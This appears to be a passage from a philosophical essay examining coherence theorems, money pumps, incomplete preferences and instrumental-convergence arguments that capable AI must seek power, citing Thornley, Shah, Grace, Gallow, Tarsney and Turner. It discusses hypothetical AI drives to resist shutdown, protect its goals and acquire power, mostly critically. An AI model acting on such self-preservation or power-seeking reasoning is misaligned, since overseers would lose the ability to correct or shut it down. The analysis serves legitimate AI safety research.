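- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get the same thing, Z, in both cases.
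- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

According to the theorem, we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose someone prefers going to a concert to seeing a film, and prefers seeing a film to staying at home. Let the concert have a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. If the axioms hold, there is some gamble between the concert and staying at home that this person likes exactly as much as the film. If that gamble gives a 40% chance of the concert, the film has a utility of 0.4. We can then predict other choices. A coin toss between the concert and staying at home has an expected utility of 0.5, so this person should prefer it to the film.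 Doubling all the utilities, or adding a million to each, would not change the predictions.

People often break the independence axiom. In a version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of *m* and $5 million a utility of *f*, the first preference requires *m* > 0.9*f*. The second requires 0.45*f* > 0.5*m*, or 0.9*f* > *m*, so no values of *m* and *f* satisfy both.

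Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a money pump. A coin toss decides whether you get to play, and a switch determines whether you would play for a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at the $1 million. Before the toss, you prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands in your favour, you now prefer the certain $1 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back, which leaves you two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

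Someone who foresaw both offers could keep the first penny, because they would know they were going to switch back. Whether an agent loses money therefore depends on what it knows and how it plans, as well as its preferences.

Trades, plans and losses don't appear in the axioms or the conclusion of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. To derive step 1 from the theorem, we would need a separate argument for each axiom, showing that an agent that breaks it is liable to a loss. An agent has to satisfy all four axioms to be an expected utility maximiser, so step 1 is false if an agent can break even one of them without being liable to a loss.

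Even some critics of the argument overlook this. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's predictions, denies that the theorem shows an AI will become an expected utility maximiser, but says the theorem does demonstrate that every other way of making decisions is exploitable.

### Completeness and the missing theorem

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent, and that a small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. The difference is easy to miss, and completeness can seem the most harmless of the axioms, because an agent that has to choose will pick one option or toss a coin.

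If you don't care which of two pots you get, and each holds ten dollar bills, you will want whichever one somebody adds a dollar to. You were *indifferent* between the pots. You may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. In that case you have a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent with even one of them is not an expected utility maximiser. That agent can still pick something when it has to, perhaps at random.

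Thornley went through the results that people had cited as coherence theorems and found that none of them establishes step 1.

| Result | What it establishes | What step 1 would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms | A link between breaking the axioms and suffering losses |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other sets of axioms | The same link |
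| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break the laws of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Any restriction on the agent's preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | A link to losses, and any restriction on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | With complete and transitive preferences, the policies that are not dominated are those that maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

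Suppose somebody thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands heads, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. They have then spent $1.30 and will get back $1 however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. It gives people a good reason to keep their probabilities consistent, but somebody whose probabilities are consistent could still have a gap in their preferences between the egg and the album.

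The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the claim, because it concerns dominated strategies. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility, but admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem doesn't apply to agents with gaps in their preferences.

Thornley also traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which leaves out completeness and so treats having no circular preferences as the same as ranking every option. The car example shows that circular preferences leave an agent worse off if it acts on them whenever it gets an offer. But an agent can avoid circular preferences without ranking every option. For example, a person can prefer a better-paid job to a worse-paid one but be unable to rank either against having children.

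### How an agent with gaps can avoid losses

Let A be the egg, A-plus the same egg with a $100 note, and B the album. An AI prefers A-plus to A, but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A-plus, and a dealer offers to swap it for B. The AI may accept, because it doesn't prefer A-plus to B. The dealer then offers A for B, and the AI may accept again. It now has the egg without the $100.

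However, this pump need not work, because the AI's preferences don't require it to accept either offer. Thornley suggests that the AI could follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the AI has given up A-plus, the rule stops it from accepting A, so it keeps the album. It loses nothing by following the rule, because it does not prefer A to the album.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it takes its own later choices into account. Suppose it must either take X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by excluding Y as worse than X and leaving it with Z, which it likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would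 also be worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have taken X at the start, because moving on could lead only to something worse.

One commenter pointed out that the rule fails under uncertainty. Suppose you turn down $100 in favour of a lottery ticket that you reasonably value more, and the ticket loses. The rule then forbids you to sell it as a souvenir for $50, because $50 is worse than the $100 you turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

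The opposite order of offers can also cause trouble. Suppose the AI starts with A and can get A-plus only by first swapping A for B. John Wentworth earlier suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers. Such an agent would refuse B and keep A, when it could have had A-plus. Thornley raises this as an objection to Wentworth's policy. But an agent that looked only at what it had already turned down could make the same mistake, since it hasn't turned anything down at the start. To avoid this, the agent also has to compare the plans open to it before it begins. Later in 2023, Sami Petersen developed a formal rule of this kind and argued that an agent could follow it without filling in its gaps.

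### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to Thornley's title. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about a kind of coherence, so it seems odd to deny that coherence theorems exist. One commenter compared the title to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the best-known one, Kenneth Arrow's, rests on assumptions that some voting systems don't satisfy. The objection to the title is fair, but it doesn't support step 1, because a theorem that assumes complete preferences can't show that an agent without them will suffer losses.

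The same commenter asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested three. An AI might need too much computation to work out how it ranks everything. It might learn human values, including their gaps. Or its developers might train it to do nothing in situations unlike those it was trained on, whatever anyone offered it. These are only sketches, but none seems far-fetched.

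Another objection is that a gap may not show in an agent's behaviour. If the AI gives up A-plus for B, the rule makes it refuse to trade B for A from then on, as if it had preferred B all along. After enough choices, its behaviour might look like that of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley agrees that this could happen, but says it might take a very long time or never happen.

Thornley's assumption that the agent knows its future offers also matters. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, it takes C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A, so it ends up with A but two cents poorer. If it had known about the later offers, it would have foreseen this and taken A at the start. One commenter noticed that the forewarned agent would even pay a penny to take A at the start, although it might have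 chosen C if no later offers were coming. It would be paying to have fewer options, which Thornley was inclined to call irrational, though the agent still avoids dominated strategies. Thornley also became less sure that we should assume advance knowledge when predicting how real AI systems will behave. Without that assumption, there may be some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

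The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in a 2022 book on money pumps, tries to show that gaps can *force* an agent into a loss. As Thornley explains it, the argument starts from the pump with the egg and the album:

1. Accepting A in exchange for B can't be irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer B, and options it can no longer get are irrelevant.
2. But accepting both offers is irrational, because the agent ends up with A when it could have kept A-plus.
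3. An irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice.
4. The first choice, swapping A-plus for B, must therefore be the irrational one.

Gustafsson infers that an agent must take A-plus whenever the alternative is to move on to a choice between A and B. He then builds a longer series of choices in which an agent that follows this rule has to accept a loss.

A commenter found Gustafsson's requirement implausible in cases like this. Suppose you have no preference between an apple and a banana, even if the banana is slightly bruised. You can take a good banana now, or wait and choose between an apple and a bruised banana. The requirement obliges you to take the good banana, because if you wait you might pick the bruised one. That would make sense if the apple and the good banana were exactly equally good, since even the slightest risk could then decide the choice. But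 if you have a gap between them, such a small risk doesn't decide it, and you could wait and take the apple.

Even if Gustafsson is right, his conclusion is about what rationality requires. To predict how AI systems will behave, we would have to replace his first step with the premise that advanced AI systems will ignore the options they have turned down. An agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't ignore them, and an AI would have a good reason to follow that rule, since it prevents losses.

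In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell make a different case against gaps. We can often picture an agent with gaps as a committee in which every member has a veto, so that the agent prefers one option to another only when no member objects. Suppose a household robot's committee has one member that cares about tidiness and another that cares about quiet. Half the robot's opportunities would gain 3 units of tidiness but lose 1 unit of quiet, and the other half would gain 3 units of quiet but lose 1 unit of tidiness. Each member vetoes the opportunities that hurt it, so the robot does nothing. If the members agreed beforehand to accept every opportunity, each could expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit per opportunity, so both would do better than they do by refusing everything.

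This seems a better argument than the money pumps, because the robot loses out even if nobody tries to exploit it. But it only works if the robot roughly knows what opportunities to expect and can commit itself. The agreement might also leave most of the gap in the robot's preferences. A robot that valued a unit of quiet at anything from a third of a unit of tidiness to three units would accept the same opportunities, and nothing so far requires this one to settle on a figure. The more varied its opportunities, the narrower that range would have to become. How close a real system would come to complete preferences therefore depends on its circumstances, and we can't work that out from the meaning of "agent".

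### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any agent's behaviour maximises some utility function. We may therefore learn nothing about an AI by calling it an expected utility maximiser.

Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches its left or right arm once a second, following a fixed list of random numbers. Over three seconds there are eight possible histories. If the list produces left-right-right, we give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, so the robot has maximised its utility. The same method works for any agent, however long it runs. We give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it would in fact do given what has happened so far, and 0 to every other history. A function that gives every history the same utility would also work, because every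 possible behaviour maximises it.

The AI that traded cars in a circle is no longer irrational either. Perhaps it wanted to own a green car, then a blue one, then a red one, then a green one again, and $30 was a fair price for that. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to somebody who pays an airline to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris, even though the airline could claim to have run a money pump.

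Thornley says that agents with gaps don't maximise expected utility, and Shah says that everything does. Both can be right, because they mean different things by it. Thornley starts with a particular set of options, such as an egg and an album, and asks whether the agent's preferences among them satisfy the axioms. Shah lets utility depend on the entire history of the world. Calling an AI a maximiser in Thornley's sense tells us something about it, but nobody has proved that every advanced AI must be one. Every AI is a maximiser in Shah's sense, which allows any utility function over histories, but so is the twitching robot. Anyone who proves the claim in Shah's sense and then uses it to predict ruthless planning has changed its meaning.

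Economists have faced a similar charge of emptiness. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy instead of what they feel, an approach called *revealed preference*. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. Critics complain that this makes it true by definition that people buy what they prefer, but the theory can still fail, as these two weeks of shopping show.

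| | Apple price | Loaf price | What the shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

Each week the shopper could have bought the other week's basket and had $2 left for more food. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, they must have preferred the first basket to the second in week 1 and the second to the first in week 2, so no single utility function fits both choices.

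We could still rescue the theory by treating an apple in week 1 as a different product from an apple in week 2, but then the theory would make no predictions that the shopper's choices could contradict. The theory makes testable predictions because economists assume that an apple is the same product in both weeks and that the shopper's tastes haven't changed. Those assumptions are empirical, and sometimes false.

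The claim that an AI maximises utility needs similar assumptions about what the AI cares about. Shah's objection works against "this AI maximises some utility function", because that claim is empty. It doesn't work against a claim like "this AI maximises its owner's profits for the year", which could easily turn out to be false.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that everything maximises some utility function but argues that it is only sometimes useful to model something that way. We have to know every twitch before we can write down the twitching robot's utility function, so the function can't help us predict the next one. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can predict that it will take an unguarded queen, even in a position nobody has seen before. When it helps to model a system as a maximiser, the system will seem to us to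 be pursuing a goal. This is a sensible reply, but we can find out whether a system is like the chess program or the twitching robot only by trying to predict its behaviour.

A defender of the original argument can also say that training would hardly ever produce an AI that wants to perform one exact series of twitches. If developers grade an AI on how much money it has made by the end of the month, they will penalise any version that spends the month swapping cars. This is plausible, and it may well be a good reason to expect AI systems to pursue results. But it is a premise about how companies train AI, and it does not follow from any theorem about preferences.

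### Coherence as a pressure

Grace grants that coherence doesn't logically imply any particular behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviours more likely. An agent that keeps wasting what it values has a reason to change, the people who build it have a reason to change it, and anyone choosing between it and a less wasteful rival has a reason to choose the rival.

In Grace's main example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 a week that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a gym without morning classes, which they could have had for $5. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted $52 a year by its own standards and has a reason to become more consistent. An outside observer could still explain away the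 choices, perhaps by supposing that the assistant enjoys agreeing to things.

This reply depends on the assistant having internal preferences distinct from its behaviour. Grace illustrates the idea with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are chatting happily, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, two AI systems could behave identically for a while even if only one had conflicting preferences that it would later try to resolve.

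Grace also expects agents that become more coherent to become more like determined pursuers of goals. Suppose an AI will buy red balls for 15 blue balls each and sell them for 10, losing 5 blue balls each time it buys and resells one. It is much more likely to settle on a single price of about 12 than to develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste less and so get more of what it already wanted. Grace says this is a guess about how such changes usually go, but it seems reasonable.

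The pressure to become coherent may still be weak. Grace notes that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still give inconsistent answers in the Allais paradox. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, denies that advanced AI systems must be coherent. It lists conditions that an agent would have to meet before it changed itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be big enough to matter, and the agent must see them as a reason to become coherent and be able to alter its own preferences. An AI that spent $1,000 on computing to remove an inconsistency that loses it $50 a year would need twenty years to get its money back.

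People might also deliberately design AI systems to have incomplete preferences. Thornley later proposed doing this so that the systems would have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, which would give them less reason to resist being shut down. The proposal may or may not work, but there would be no need to test it if advanced AI had complete preferences by definition.

### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

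Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the argument as a whole fails, though in a way that helps us think about how to model advanced AI. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper lists three claims that would let us predict what AI systems will do: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's agent with gaps is a problem for the second claim, and Shah's twitching robot for the third.

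The first claim is a forecast, and how likely it is depends on which losses we mean. A company's AI purchasing agent probably wouldn't keep paying a dealer to swap the same three cars, since somebody would notice and fix it. But avoiding every possible loss would take an enormous amount of calculation, and many of the trades in philosophers' examples may never come up. Businesses tolerate small losses from theft and bad contracts when preventing them would cost more.

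Yudkowsky's more modest version of the claim is that if an AI is much more intelligent than we are, we shouldn't expect to catch it acting on circular preferences, so it may be best for us to think of it as coherent even if it isn't perfectly so. Similarly, an amateur can't spot a strong chess program's mistakes, although a stronger program can. This seems right about large and obvious losses. But an agent that has gaps in its preferences but follows a sensible rule wouldn't look foolish to us either, so even if an AI never visibly wastes anything, that would not show that it maximises expected utility.

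We can now sort the claims in this debate by the kind of support they need.

| Claim | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices fit the calculation | Definition | True by stipulation |
| An agent's preferences fit the calculation if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Theorem | Proved |
| An agent that pays for every swap it prefers, and has circular preferences, can lose money for nothing | Theorem | Easy to prove |
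| Every agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies | Often presented as a theorem | Not established by any of the theorems people cite, and apparently false of some agents with gaps |
| Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories | Theorem | Proved, but compatible with every possible behaviour |
| A rational agent ought to have complete preferences | Norm | Disputed |
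| Advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation | Forecast | Plausible for large, obvious losses |
| Advanced AI systems will care mainly about results, such as money or points | Forecast | Depends on how developers train them |
| Pressure towards coherence will close most of their gaps | Forecast | Unknown |

Researchers can already look for evidence on the last forecast with the egg and album test. They can ask an AI system to choose repeatedly between two very different outcomes, then improve one slightly and see whether the system starts choosing it every time. If it does, it was probably indifferent between the original outcomes, but if small improvements don't change its choices, it may have a gap. Such tests are easiest with language models, whose preferences researchers have begun to measure.

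## Arguments that capable AI must seek power

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and a robot whose goal is to cure malaria both have a use for money, electricity and information. People often infer from this idea that almost any capable AI would compete with humans for power. On some meanings of "power", power is useful by definition, and there are also theorems about agents with randomly chosen goals, but the prediction about real AI systems follows from neither.

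### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any efficient goal-directed system would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), his argument was meant to apply whatever the system's main goal was, even if nobody programmed these drives in. But Omohundro made an exception for drives that somebody explicitly counteracts, so a capable AI could lack them.

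Bostrom's version is more cautious. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", while Bostrom calls self-preservation a convergent instrumental value. A drive affects what a system does, but something can have instrumental value for an agent that never tries to get it. Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis connects the two ideas, and each of its qualifications leaves something open.

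| Bostrom's words | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Having certain things "would increase the chances" of an agent achieving its goal | What it would cost the agent to get them |
| This holds for "a wide range" of final goals | Whether these include the goals that AI systems will actually have |
| It also holds for "a wide range" of situations | Whether AI systems will often be in those situations |
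| "implying" | Why agents would go after everything that would help them |
| Many intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue these things | How likely they are, and how far they would go |

Later writers sometimes drop these qualifications. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats most of Bostrom's wording but writes that the thesis "establishes" that several instrumental values are convergent. The thesis can't establish this, because it is the claim that needs support. The inference introduced by "implying" needs the most support, because it turns a statement about what would help an agent into a prediction about what the agent will do.

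### When power is useful by definition

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list would be useful to a superintelligence. He points out that we can even make power useful by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is always useful, because that meaning excludes any drawbacks.

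Gallow compares this to saying that birthday candles are useful to an agent that gives up nothing to get them. The agent might find a use for them, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry birthday candles. Power in this sense also depends on what the agent wants. A machine that counts sand might gain power by getting a better sieve, which needn't reduce anybody else's power.

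Other writers define power as having more options. The claim that power is useful is then not true by definition, and may not be true in every case. Someone choosing dinner may prefer a short menu because a long one takes more time to read. People may also resent someone who has more options than they do.

Carlsmith remarks that power is useful "almost by definition," but his next sentence, which Tarsney quotes, is more careful: an agent pursuing problematic objectives in unintended ways "will generally have incentives, other things equal," to gain and keep power. The words "generally" and "other things equal" would be unnecessary if this were a matter of definition. The word "incentives" is riskier because, as Gallow warns, "the AI will be incentivised to get power" could mean that power would help the AI or that it would be rational for the AI to seek it. He calls it a motte and bailey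 when people show that power would help and conclude that the AI will pursue it.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

A billion dollars would help Gallow to achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends not only on how useful it would be, but also on what the pursuit would require, the risks and the alternatives.

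Gallow also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. A fleet of delivery vans might be useful if the machine already owned one. But given its goal, it would be irrational to stop to acquire vans, improve its own mind or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with far fewer downsides than we can. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there will be few is assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer seems to overlook that greater ability could reduce the time a project takes and the chance that it fails, whatever the machine wants. But acquiring resources first, even quickly, would still delay getting the milk.

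Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together, each stronger than the one before:

- **Goal realisation:** some things would make agents more likely to achieve their final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

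Thorstad wants to be paid his salary, and money would help him with many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and most people wouldn't enjoy ruling it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about survival. Something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. If a robot wants to fetch coffee but cares more about obeying its owner, and the owner tells it to shut down, staying on would help it fetch the coffee but wouldn't serve its goals overall.

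To conclude that AI systems will engage in catastrophic goal pursuit, we need a reason to expect them to care far too little about human disempowerment, or to care more about something else. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everybody tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad replies that models trained on vast amounts of human writing understand instructions much better than that. This is true, but a model can understand what we meant without caring about it, so we also need evidence about how models behave.

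### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also assumes that acquiring huge amounts of resources would *promote* almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promote" means here. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to say what we are comparing the action with.

Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. That alternative can't always be doing nothing. In one of Sharadin's examples, Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing more. Doing nothing therefore promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. On Sharadin's account, doing nothing *rather than* sending another email promotes Artie's goal.

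A conclusion that sounds frightening can therefore be harmless. For almost any goal a man might have, eating people would serve him better than eating poison. It would be misleading to conclude that he has a reason to eat people. We would need to worry only if he were likely to face that choice.

Almost any AI would do better with extreme amounts of resources than with none. Sharadin points out that giving every agent a basic income would keep them from facing that choice. The more worrying claim, that almost any AI would do better with extreme amounts than with moderate ones, is false for many goals. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

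One reply is that some goals are open-ended. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use another computer. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most AI systems would have such goals. He also argues that even when having more resources would be useful, pursuing them may not be, because trying to get extreme amounts is harder and can fail in worse ways.

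Some philosophers think that an action can also promote a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. If a machine aims to count every grain of sand, each grain it counts does this, but buying a warehouse doesn't unless the goal also involves a warehouse. This account doesn't help Bostrom, but on its own it seems to leave out ordinary preparation, such as buying a notebook to record the count. Its supporters therefore usually combine it with an account based on probability.

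Gum is an easy case because one dollar is enough. People will also want AI for hard tasks, such as curing diseases, where a moderate budget may well be too small. Whether more resources would be worth pursuing then depends on the task, the budget and the risks of trying to get more. This supports Sharadin's main point that we can't infer a dangerous reason for action without knowing something about the agent's goals.

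### What random desires favour

Gallow also tests the thesis on terms that favour Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and grants that its desires are random. Before we learn anything about those desires, we have no reason to expect Sia to like one possible future more than another, and learning how much it likes one gives us no information about how much it likes the others. The puzzle about random chords showed that weighting goals equally is questionable, but Gallow asks what would follow from it.

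Gallow proves that if Sia faces a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to seize a power station. One critic objected that instrumental convergence is about putting oneself in a better position for later, which Sia can't do with only a single choice. Gallow replied that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to series of choices. Overall, he finds three biases.

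**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D. The value of the coin toss is the average of the values of C and D, so it is less likely than A or B to be extremely good or bad. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, it will choose A about 35% of the time, B about 35% and the coin toss about 30%.

**Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes, which become available on five successive days. The first prize has a one in five chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia has an 80% chance of waiting.

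**Keeping its desires.** Suppose Sia will soon choose between A and B, and can first change its desires so that it would choose A. There are three possible results: it changes its desires and gets A, keeps them and gets A, or keeps them and gets B. If its present desires rank these results at random, changing is best only one time in three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He gives an example in which a preference for more choices works against survival. Sia, an AI with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same decision again. Roulette can lead to more choices, so random desires favour it.

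Gallow adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Sia might be slightly more likely to exterminate humans than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to exterminate them.

### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney thinks Gallow overlooks something true in the idea that agents seek power. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries (outcomes with probabilities), without mentioning the agent's goals. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts the arguments that advanced AI must do so. He also assumes that their utilities are random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, nothing is ruled out, and no agent is indifferent between all the outcomes.

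An example shows how the definitions work. A town will get a library, a park or a stadium, and an AI can influence which one it gets. The AI assigns a utility of 1 to the library, 0.6 to the park and 0 to the stadium.

**Inclusion.** One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose an AI can choose between a position where it can get the library or the park and one where it can get the library, the park or the stadium. If its utilities are random, it has a 1/3 chance of liking the stadium best, in which case it chooses theSecond position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good for it, and it picks one at random. It therefore chooses the more powerful position with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose more power in this sense.

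**Interiority.** A position gives more power in this stricter sense if it extends the weaker position's lotteries in every direction. Suppose that in the weaker position each building has a 1/3 chance, whatever the AI does. In the stronger one, the AI can raise any building's chance to 1/2, which lowers the other two to 1/4 each. Its expected utility is 1.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53 in the weaker position and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65 in the stronger one. Any agent that prefers some buildings to others could gain in the same way, by moving some probability from a building it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney therefore proves that a random agent has probability 1 of choosing more power in this sense.

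Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so inclusion and interiority can rarely rank them. Tarsney's next definition, **permuted inclusion**, compares only how much influence an agent has, regardless of which outcomes it can influence. It lets us swap the names of the outcomes before checking for inclusion. Here position C offers one lottery and position D offers two.

| | Library | Park | Stadium | Expected utility |
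|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.70 |
| Position D, option 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.63 |
| Position D, option 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.57 |

If we swap "library" and "park", C's lottery turns into D's option 1. D also has option 2, so D gives more power in this sense. But our AI prefers C, because it likes the library best. An AI that assigned a utility of 1 to the park and 0.6 to the library would choose D, because it would expect up to 0.77 from D and 0.63 from C. Random utilities are equally likely to favour the library or the park, so a random agent is equally likely to choose C or D. Tarsney proves that a random agent is never less likely to choose more of this kind of power, but this example shows that it need not be more likely. If we swap names and then require interiority, a random agent is again more likely than not to choose more power.

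Tarsney accepts that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but says they aren't tautologies, except perhaps in the sense that all of mathematics is. His definitions don't mention usefulness or drawbacks, so he has to prove that random agents would choose power. The results also imply that agents may give something up to get power. In the interiority example, our AI would try for the stronger position even at an almost 18% risk of getting the stadium for certain instead, since 0.82 × 0.65 is still about 0.53.

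The same results give some support to more specific claims about self-preservation and gathering information. A destroyed AI can't influence anything, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. If it survived, it could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would also have other options. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney points out that these arguments are idealised. For example, information is almost never free, and people may treat an idle robot differently from one that no longer exists.

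### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions can compare every pair and still correctly predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In the same town, suppose position E lets the AI veto one building, leaving the other two with a 1/2 chance each. Position F lets it raise one building's chance to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

| The AI's utilities for the three buildings | Expected utility in E | Expected utility in F |
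|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0 and 0 (hard to please) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An AI that likes two of the buildings wants to block the third, while an AI that likes only one wants to promote that one. To predict which position a random AI will choose, we need to know how common each pattern of preferences is. We can't work this out from the meaning of "power" or from Tarsney's assumptions about random goals.

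*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is much more informative about an AI with a good chance of controlling nearly everything than about one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. An agent that already expects to get most of what it wants might not seek even near-absolute power.

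Gaining power in Tarsney's sense also need not reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't give way are more likely to have to compete, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

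### Turner's theorems and the choice of states

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about power in a setting closer to reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states, receives a reward in each and may care less about later rewards. Thorstad explains their definition of the power of a state *s*:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is its reward for being in *s* now, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. Subtracting the present reward leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

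Suppose a patient AI can either shut down for good or go to a landing and then choose one of two rooms to stay in for good. The shutdown state and the two rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order. The formula gives the shutdown state a power of 2, its average reward. The landing has a power of about 2.67, because the better of the two rooms is worth 2 in a third of the possible orders and 3 in the rest. In four of the six orders, the AI does best by staying on.

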